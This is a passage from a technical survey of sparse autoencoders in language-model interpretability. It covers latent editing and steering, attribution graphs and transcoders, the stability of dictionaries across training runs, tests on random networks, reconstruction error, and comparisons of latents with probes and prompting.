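Some latents are easier to understand from their effects than from the text that activates them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that was active mainly on sentences about business and competition but made words about war more likely. Together, these facts suggest that the latent relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

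Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to find a latent's effects on the network's output. The first multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the network's output matrix, which converts a residual-stream vector into a score for each possible next token. This takes only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores how later layers process the direction. The second method sets the latent to a high value on a few random prompts and measures which token scores change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a description of the latent based on the most affected tokens.

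Researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This is a lenient test, because a description can pass even if several of its sentences fail to activate the latent. For the output test, the researchers amplified the latent and two random ones in turn while the network generated text. A language model then had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

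Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on output did better on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best. This fits the earlier finding in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that even the most confident neuron descriptions from Bills and colleagues had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

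### Editing a latent without losing the reconstruction error

To test a latent's effect, the researcher changes its value while the network is running. Let h be the activation vector, z its code, D the dictionary and b the decoder bias. The autoencoder's reconstruction is b + Dz, and its error is

e = h − (b + Dz)

Suppose we change the code from z to z′. The decoder then returns b + Dz′. Adding back the original error gives

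h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

If an edit changes only latent i, from zᵢ to zᵢ′, it adds (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ to the activation vector, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The rest of the vector does not change, including everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

If we used b + Dz′ alone, we would also remove e, and the measured effect would combine the edit with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. In the example of three directions in a plane, the input 2d₁ + 0.5d₂ gives h = (1.75, 0.43), but the encoder misses the second feature and returns the code (1.75, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (1.75, 0), so the error e is (0, 0.43).

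| Edit | Result with the error kept | Result with the error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (1.75, 0.43) | (1.75, 0) |
| First latent set to zero | (0, 0.43) | (0, 0) |

If we drop the error, setting the first latent to zero also removes the second feature completely, so we might wrongly conclude that the first latent represented both. Dropping the error changes the vector even if we don't edit any latents. If we keep the error, the second feature remains, but the result is not exactly 0.5d₂ = (−0.25, 0.43), because the encoder estimated the first feature as 1.75 instead of 2 and the edit left a small part of it behind.

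In the earlier Pythia-70M test, the reconstructions alone raised perplexity from 25 to 40. If setting a latent to zero then raised perplexity to 41, comparing that with the original 25 would greatly exaggerate the latent's importance.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues used the error-preserving edit for steering, or changing a network's output by altering its activations. On every token, they set the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value. When asked about itself, the model then identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model altered this way, called Golden Gate Claude.

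The team had described the latent using only the text that activated it, then tested it on prompts that don't normally activate it, so the result is independent evidence for the description. Adding this direction was enough to make the model talk about the bridge, but the edit took the latent far outside its normal range, so the result does not show how the model uses the direction at normal strength.

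Interesting results usually required values like these. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents would normally be active together. Setting a latent to 100 times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token.

The effects of other latents are harder to explain as a tendency to mention related words. Increasing the code-error latent on a correct program made the model predict an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the result the program would have given without the mistake. Another latent was active on functions that add numbers. When the team amplified it on a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as adding its inputs.

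Ablation tests whether a network's output on ordinary text depends on a latent by setting the latent to zero where it is normally active. If the output changes in the expected way, the latent's direction contributed to the original output. The network may still have used the direction even if nothing changes, because another pathway may carry the same information.

Setting a latent to zero is not always the most precise way to remove a concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that sparse autoencoders gave more precise control than the networks' own neurons when the edit only partly suppressed the units.

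Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several controls for intervention experiments. One is to run the procedure without changing the sparse code, which should leave the output unchanged. Another is to add an unrelated direction of the same size, which tests whether any equally large change would have the same effect. Researchers can also set the latent to values it takes naturally and measure effects on behaviour that should stay the same.

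### Changing the output by an unused route

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect even when researchers have misidentified the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a direction combined two components: one that was correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but was normally dormant.

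Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for text about France and −1 for text about Spain, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but a positive value would make the network output "Paris" and a negative value would make it output "Madrid". On ordinary text, the network computes its answer from other activations.

Now take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The dot product of v with the French vector (1, 0) is 0.71, and with the Spanish vector (−1, 0) it is −0.71. To give the French vector the Spanish value along v, we subtract 1.41v, which gives (0, −1). The second coordinate is now negative, so the network outputs "Madrid".

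The edit works only because it turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which the unedited network never uses. Copying only the first coordinate from the Spanish vector has no effect, because later layers ignore it. Copying only the second has no effect either, because it is 0 in both vectors. The edit's success therefore does not show that v is where the network stores the country.

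The second coordinate never varies on ordinary text, so an autoencoder trained on that text would be unlikely to include it in a latent's decoder direction. But even a small component can matter if the edit is large. With a decoder direction close to (1, 0.05), raising the latent by 10 would add about 0.5 to the second coordinate. Testing the latent at values it takes on ordinary text reduces this risk.

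### Sparse feature circuits

Editing one latent does not show what made it active or which later latents pass on its effect. Marks and colleagues (2025) addressed this with sparse feature circuits, graphs that connect the latents involved in a particular task. The labels McCann analysed come from this project, and many concern grammar, such as "singular subjects" and "promotes plural verbs".

Ablating every latent separately would take too long, so researchers first estimate the effects. Let m be a measure of the output, such as how much the network prefers "are" to "is", and let ∇m be its gradient with respect to the activation vector. Setting latent i to zero changes the vector by −zᵢdᵢ, so the change in m is approximately

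−zᵢ(dᵢ · ∇m)

One backward pass through the network gives ∇m, which we can use to calculate this estimate for every latent at that site. Researchers call zᵢ(dᵢ · ∇m) the latent's attribution. The estimate is accurate for small changes but can fail when later layers respond nonlinearly.

Templeton and colleagues compared attribution estimates with the effects of real ablations on two prompts. The ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with the latents' activations. How strongly a latent activated on a prompt was therefore a poor guide to its importance for the output.

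Sparse feature circuits also include a node for the reconstruction error at each site. If the error nodes account for much of the effect on the output, the latents do not fully explain the behaviour. Attribution can also estimate the connections between nodes, but it only identifies candidates to test. To confirm that one latent acts through another, a researcher has to change the first and check that the second responds and carries the effect to the output.

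### Transcoders

The connection between two latents is hard to interpret when an MLP lies between them. An autoencoder trained on the MLP's input and another trained on its output describe the vectors before and after it, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect of an input latent on an output latent can vary from one token to the next.

Transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) applied to this problem, replace the reconstruction task with a prediction task. They read the MLP's input x and try to predict its output. The training loss is

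‖MLP(x) − (b + Dz)‖² + sparsity penalty

where z is a sparse code computed from x. Each latent now describes a small part of the MLP's work, since its encoder weights determine when it is active and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a latent in an early layer has the value zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, and a latent in a later layer has encoder direction wⱼ. If we leave out rescaling between layers, the early latent's direct contribution to the later one's reading is

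zᵢ(wⱼ · dᵢ)

The term in brackets is the same for every input. If it is 0.3, an early latent with the value 2 always adds 0.6 to the later reading. The formula leaves out any indirect effects through attention or other MLPs.

A good transcoder shows that a sparse set of latents can approximate what the MLP does, but the MLP may calculate its output in a different way, since different calculations can give the same result.

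### Attribution graphs

Templeton and colleagues suspected that networks often spread one feature over several layers, so an autoencoder or transcoder for a single layer would capture only part of it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders to address this problem. Each latent is computed from the MLP input at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

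The researchers used these latents to build attribution graphs, which trace how a network arrives at its answer to one prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. Each connection is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another.

The transcoder can replace the MLPs in two ways. A full replacement model uses only the transcoder's predictions, so its output can differ from the original network's. A local replacement model adds the prediction errors back, which preserves the original MLP outputs on a given prompt. This is the same precaution as keeping e when editing a latent.

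Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task for which researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number greater than 11. Hanna and colleagues (2023) had found MLP neurons that make later years more likely and earlier ones less likely, depending on the starting year.

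Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 latents for each of the network's 12 layers. It had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. As expected, many connections in the prompt's attribution graph led from the last part of "1711" to the position where the network predicts the next token.

To see what the most influential latents did, the team added up each one's decoder directions over the later layers. They then took the dot product of each sum with the output direction for every possible year, and repeated this for about 100 starting years. Several latents favoured later years, but they did not match the known neurons closely. One of the most influential favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a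 lookup table than a general comparison.

Some latents had no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One favoured even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example after "pros and". Another influential latent favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task required.

These differences could mean that the transcoder divides the calculation differently than the network does. They could also come from the analysis, which considered each latent separately and selected latents from a single prompt. Goodfire suggests combining results from many prompts, which might remove irrelevant latents and bring the circuit closer to the one Hanna and colleagues found.

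## Whether the dictionary reflects what the network learned

The tests in the previous section examine latents one at a time. They can show that the Golden Gate Bridge latent has a clear meaning and affects the output, but not that the dictionary as a whole matches the features the network learned. If it did, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find the same latents, and one trained on a network that has learned nothing should do clearly worse. The dictionary should also leave little out, and one direction should be enough to represent each feature.

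### Training the same autoencoder twice

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up before comparing them. They used an algorithm that gives each latent a different partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold is far above chance, since a random direction in the 768 dimensions of the MLP's output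 would have a similarity of only about 0.15 with its best match among 32,768 others.

Two dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some latents may be unique to one run no matter how many runs a researcher compares.

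Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test from the previous section. Its partner in the other run was almost perpendicular to it and had a vague description about characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation vectors rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

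### How much the disagreement matters

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good choice of design and settings can make dictionaries much more consistent across training runs. The team trained several autoencoder designs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and chose, for each design, the settings that gave the most similar dictionaries across three runs. For TopK, the decoder directions of paired latents had an average similarity of about 0.80.

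The average similarity of 0.80 is not the share of latents that the runs had in common, since the average would also be 0.80 if three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.2. Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent was active. The average similarity was 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than about 26,700 times. Different runs therefore agree least on rare concepts, which need the widest dictionaries.

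The two studies differ on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries overlapped less than those trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, but Song and colleagues found that TopK was among the most consistent designs. The studies used different sites and dictionary sizes, and only Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

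Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average share was about 75%, but most latents recurred in nearly all of the other dictionaries or in almost none.

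The stable latents, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, carried most of the information. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the reconstruction and, separately, removed four times as many unstable latents, which recurred in at most 5% of runs. They removed more of the unstable latents because these are active less often. Removing the stable latents still reduced the explained variance and worsened the model's predictions far more. Descriptions of the unstable latents mostly concerned parts of words, capital letters and punctuation, whereas descriptions of the stable ones more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles.

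The unstable directions had some structure. They were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective size of about 60% of all the dimensions compared with 80%, and the subspace that best fitted them in one run also fitted those of other runs. Different runs seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways. But even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large, so the agreement between runs is less striking than it would be for a small region.

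Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from many runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder, so a researcher can have a more stable dictionary without losing much accuracy. But with further training, some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

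Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent's recurrence in every run does not validate its meaning. All the runs minimise the same loss, so they share its biases. In the earlier example of hedging, where a single latent had to describe two correlated features, every run would produce the same mixture of the two.

Disagreement between runs does not prove that the latents are wrong either. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. The best-matching latents averaged 0.95 similarity to the true directions, but the dictionaries averaged only 0.77 similarity to each other. With more latents than features, the autoencoders could represent the same features in several acceptable ways, and each run learned a different one.

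### When a dictionary is unique

The theorems described earlier guarantee a unique sparse code for a known dictionary. Song and colleagues use the spark condition to answer the separate question of whether the data also determine the dictionary. A dictionary satisfies this condition at sparsity k if two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same vector. The three directions in the plane satisfy it for k = 1, but not for k = 2, because d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃.

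Song and colleagues adapt a theorem stating that a suitable finite set of sparse codes is enough to determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries that meet the spark condition both reconstruct the resulting vectors exactly, with at most k active latents each time, they are the same apart from the order and scaling of their directions. For n latents, the set contains

k × (number of ways to choose k of the n latents)²

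codes. With 16 latents and k = 3, this is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and k = 32, it is more than 10²⁰⁰. The theorem therefore shows that an overcomplete dictionary can be unique in principle, but no data set for a language model could meet its requirement. The requirement may be much stricter than necessary. In a test with 16 true features in eight dimensions and k = 3, TopK autoencoders reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions from only 50,000 examples, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU autoencoders. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which autoencoders trained on language models do not achieve.

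In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked which dictionary minimises reconstruction error. Their autoencoder uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder and has no biases or L1 penalty. They assume that each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. As S approaches 1, the true feature directions give the lowest possible error. If there are also as many latents as features, those directions are the only solution, apart from their order.

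The proof relies on the case from the first section, where very rare features almost always occur alone and a ReLU removes the interference. When several features are active, the same encoder can fail badly. Cui and colleagues give an example with three directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for which the encoder outputs the code (0.3, 0, 0). No encoder could recover these strengths, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation vector.

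Cui and colleagues conclude that complete recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. But they assume that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and a space of m dimensions has room for at most 2m such directions. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 1,536 features, far fewer than the superposition hypothesis suggests, so neither their guarantee nor their negative result applies directly to a language model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* starts from a different statistical model of the data and proves that a version of its bias-adjusting method can recover every feature.

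An autoencoder can fail to recover the true features even with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions; BatchTopK found three. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to identify the dictionary.

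When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The test is harder than a language model because it has only 100 dimensions, and residual streams usually have many more. In 100 dimensions, overlap with 20 active features typically changes a latent's reading by about 0.45, nearly half the strength of a real feature. However, the test is easier in that its features occur independently of each other.

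Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that better training will not make dictionaries unique, because the loss depends only on the activation vectors at one layer and not on how the network produces or uses them. They propose describing how the residual stream changes from layer to layer, and prove that enough data determine a set of numbers that characterises this change. These numbers do not form a readable list of features. In a test on a well-understood language task, the directions associated with these numbers predicted the effects of ablations less accurately than principal components did.

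### Autoencoders trained on random networks

The seed experiments keep the language model fixed, while another kind of test replaces it with a network that has learned nothing. If an autoencoder's latents score equally well with that network, high scores cannot be evidence that the latents reflect what a trained network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a revision of the study of randomly initialized transformers mentioned earlier. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix the same. In another, they randomized everything except the trained vectors that represent the input and output tokens. A third version used the model's original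 weights from before training. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

They trained TopK autoencoders on all these versions and used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 latents from each. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's were close to chance. The reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

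An autoencoder trained on a random network can learn latents that are easy to describe because the network still processes the same word consistently. Each token starts with its own vector, and random layers can change this vector while keeping it distinct from the others. The autoencoder can therefore learn a latent that responds to one particular word, and a description such as "the word 'river'" will predict its activity well. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve the sparse structure of the text or even add to it, but they do not establish the cause.

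The trained and randomised models did differ in how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. In the randomised models, latents usually responded to only one or a few tokens, regardless of depth. Token variety is only an indirect measure of abstractness, since a latent could also respond to many unrelated words. But the result shows that two sets of latents can have similar average scores and still differ in what they respond to.

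The test is therefore more informative about the scores than about any particular latent. Suppose 85% of latents from a trained network and 80% from a random one pass a description test. Passing then makes it only slightly more likely that a latent reflects something the network learned, but this is no reason to think it doesn't. The code-error latent from the previous section, for example, needs a different explanation from one that responds to a single word.

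### Random directions in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder directions were random, and training adjusted only the decoder and the activation thresholds. A third version let the decoder directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

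These autoencoders were trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and have 73,728 latents each. The table gives results for an L0 of about 160, except for the range, which covers several L0 values.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
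| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test replaces some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The aim is to change one fact, such as the country the city is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of success at these two goals. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would meet only the second goal. The versions with a random encoder or decoder scored only moderately higher.

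Other scores barely differed between trained autoencoders and random ones. When the decoder directions stayed near their random starting values, the average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. Another test measured how well the single best latent could detect a known property, such as a text's language or sentiment. An autoencoder with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with a property by chance.

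In the "soft-frozen" version, which came closest to full training, a latent can still learn a great deal about a feature. Let r be a decoder direction's random start and f a feature direction perpendicular to it. The rule allows the direction 0.8r + 0.6f because its cosine similarity to r is 0.8, but its similarity to f is also high, at 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

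This calculation also helps to interpret the seed experiments. Two runs that started from unrelated directions r and r′ could learn 0.8r + 0.6f and 0.8r′ + 0.6f for the same feature. These have a similarity of only 0.36, below the threshold of 0.7 for a match. A latent that recurs in nearly every run has probably moved much further from its start, so near-random directions are a poor explanation for the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found, though they could explain some of the unstable ones. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions often stay close to their starting values in ordinary training, but they present this only as a hypothesis about how autoencoders learn. They describe their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

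### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a stable and meaningful dictionary would be incomplete if the network used information that the dictionary misses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ in public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 247,000 activation vectors, fitting their predictions on 150,000 and testing them on the rest.

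One study tested how well a linear function of the activation vector x can predict the autoencoder's error. If the autoencoder lacks a latent for some feature, the prediction should be quite good. Suppose that x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and that the dictionary contains only d₁. The error is then s₂d₂, which a linear function can calculate exactly as (x·d₂)d₂. If the missing feature is either absent or present at strength 1, x·d₂ also equals the squared length of the error.

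Linear functions predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length for most of the autoencoders. They also predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, typically about half. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens. Some of the predictable error could have come from reconstructions that were too short, but then the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, the activation being reconstructed, and its cosine similarity to x was only about 0.5.

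Engels and colleagues then split the error into a part that a linear function could predict and a remainder, which they call nonlinear error. As dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, the predictable part shrank, as expected if new latents were supplying missing features. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes in the middle layers and fell slightly in some others.

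To find out whether the nonlinear error contained features the autoencoder had not learned, researchers trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features of the kind a sparse autoencoder can find. The nonlinear part still affected the model's predictions, and the effect of each part was roughly proportional to its size.

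A slower, more thorough search for the best code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the one-pass encoder is not the main cause of that error. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues expect this error to stay constant in even wider dictionaries, but this is an extrapolation from the sizes they tested. If they are right, adding latents will never account for everything the network represents at that layer.

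### Features that lie on a circle

A dictionary can also fail because a feature is not a single direction. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Changing an activation vector's position on the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

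If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, and moving two days ahead is the same rotation whatever the starting day. No single direction contains this information. For example, the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so it does not show whether a day comes before or after Monday.

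A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct the circle exactly by giving each day its own latent and setting the threshold between 0.62 and 1, so that only one latent is active at a time. Someone reading the descriptions would find seven separate latents, from "Monday" to "Sunday". The order of the days would appear only in the angles between the decoder directions.

The problem is harder if the values are continuous, as they might be for the time of day. Suppose that points are spread evenly around the whole circle and only the latent nearest to each point is active. With n evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is

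½ × (1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n))

| Latents on the circle | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.065 |
| 14 | 0.017 |
| 28 | 0.004 |

Beyond seven latents, each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, but no number of latents makes the description complete. The smooth improvement with dictionary size described earlier can also arise this way, without a long list of rare features.

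All the latents can also rotate around the circle together without changing the average error, so each rotated set fits the data equally well. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument for concept manifolds, which are concepts that occupy a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Such a concept can have several equally valid dictionaries, so different runs are likely to produce different ones.

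A circle alone would not explain the low overlap between runs, because with seven latents, the nearest latent in another run is at most about 26 degrees away, a similarity of at least 0.9. The mismatch can be much greater in regions with many dimensions, such as those the unstable latents occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data whose true features lay in a region with few dimensions. The autoencoders found the region reliably, but their individual latents did not match the true features.

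A researcher who knows that a circular feature exists can analyse the latents that represent it as a group. Engels, Liao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and examining each group's combined reconstruction. The individual latents help to find the feature, but someone still has to decide which of them belong together.

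### The shapes an encoder can isolate

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every encoder design carries an assumption about the shape of the concepts it can find. The assumption follows from the rules that determine when a latent is active.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so the boundary between active and inactive is flat, like a straight line across a plane. Such a latent can be specific to a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

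Suppose a network represents small, medium and large numbers at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent with a threshold of 2.5 isolates the large numbers, and one with a negative weight can isolate the small ones. But no flat boundary separates the medium numbers from both other groups, so no single latent can isolate them. One latent that takes the values 1, 2 and 3 would reconstruct all the vectors perfectly, so the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

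TopK compares the latents with each other instead. If an activation vector, measured from the decoder bias, doubles in length, every reading doubles too, and the ranking stays the same. Only the vector's direction therefore determines which latents are active. This works well for concepts that differ in direction, but in the example the small, medium and large numbers would all activate the same latents. A fixed k also doesn't allow for concepts that need several dimensions.

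Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder that instead activates latents according to how far the activation vector is from a set of learned points. A latent centred on distance 2 could then respond only to the medium numbers. They found that changing the encoder can reveal some concepts and hide others. An autoencoder may therefore lack a latent for a concept that the network did learn, because the concept doesn't fit the shape its encoder assumes.

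## Sparse autoencoders compared with probes, prompts and neurons

A dictionary that misses some features and changes between training runs may still be useful if it helps researchers do something better than simpler tools can. That depends mainly on whether they already know what they are looking for. If they do, they can collect labelled examples of it or ask the model for it in a prompt. A ready-made list of latents is more useful when they don't yet know what to label or ask for.

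### Detecting a known property

The usual tool for detecting a known property is a linear probe, the kind of classifier used in the first-letter experiments. Training on labelled texts adjusts weights w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b is positive when the activation vector x comes from a text with the property and negative otherwise. A researcher can instead train the same kind of classifier on a sparse autoencoder's code z, often allowing it to use only a few latents.

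The encoder computes the latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks, and the reconstruction error means they usually contain less. A classifier trained on the latents can therefore only do better if they make the property easier to learn. With 20 labelled texts and 2,304 dimensions, many sets of weights separate the examples perfectly, and most will do worse on new text. If one latent already tracks the property, the classifier only has to find it and set a threshold.

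A search for the right latent can also select one that matches the labels by chance. Suppose each latent is active on a random half of all texts. With ten labelled texts, a given latent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with every label, so a dictionary of 65,536 latents would contain about 64 perfect matches by chance. Real latents are active much less often, but a wide dictionary still has many accidental matches when labels are scarce.

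In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on latents with ordinary probes in conditions where latents ought to help most: few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. Probes on latents won on some data sets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing among all of these for each data set, did not consistently improve on choosing among the ordinary methods alone.

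Other researchers had reported better results for latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers based on latents from Gemma models did well against a probe that read only the last token's activation vector. If a long passage mentions a dog once near the beginning, the last token's vector may contain little information about it, but a classifier that uses a latent's values on every token can still detect it. Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the ordinary probe access to every token, with learned weights for combining them, and this reduced the apparent advantage of the latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that both studies examined ways of combining tokens, so token combination alone can't explain why they disagree. Isolating the cause would require a comparison that uses the same model, data,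 selection of latents and classifier.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the activation vectors worked very well, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a few latents did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but did not abandon it, and DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

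Both kinds of probe need labels, so using an autoencoder does not save the work of labelling. Training the autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. A linear probe for 2,304 dimensions has 2,305 adjustable numbers, while an autoencoder with 16,384 latents has more than 75 million weights. Using a public dictionary avoids most of this computation, but only if the dictionary has latents for the property in question. A person can read the descriptions of the latents a classifier uses and notice, for example, that it relies on an accidental difference between the two groups of texts. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could detect such problems about as well with simpler methods.

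### Steering towards a known concept

Golden Gate Claude showed that a latent can change what a model writes, but not that this is the best way to do it. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares latents with prompts, finetuning and other ways of steering. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its fluency f, for how well it follows the instruction, i, and for how well it includes the target concept, c. The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

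3/(1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall rating of 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall rating is zero, so a method that makes the model mention baseball in every sentence is rated zero if the text is nonsense.

Prompting did best. Wu and colleagues had another model write an instruction to include the concept, then placed it before the user's request. Latents scored below several simple baselines and well below LoRA, which finetunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, connects this result to a broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

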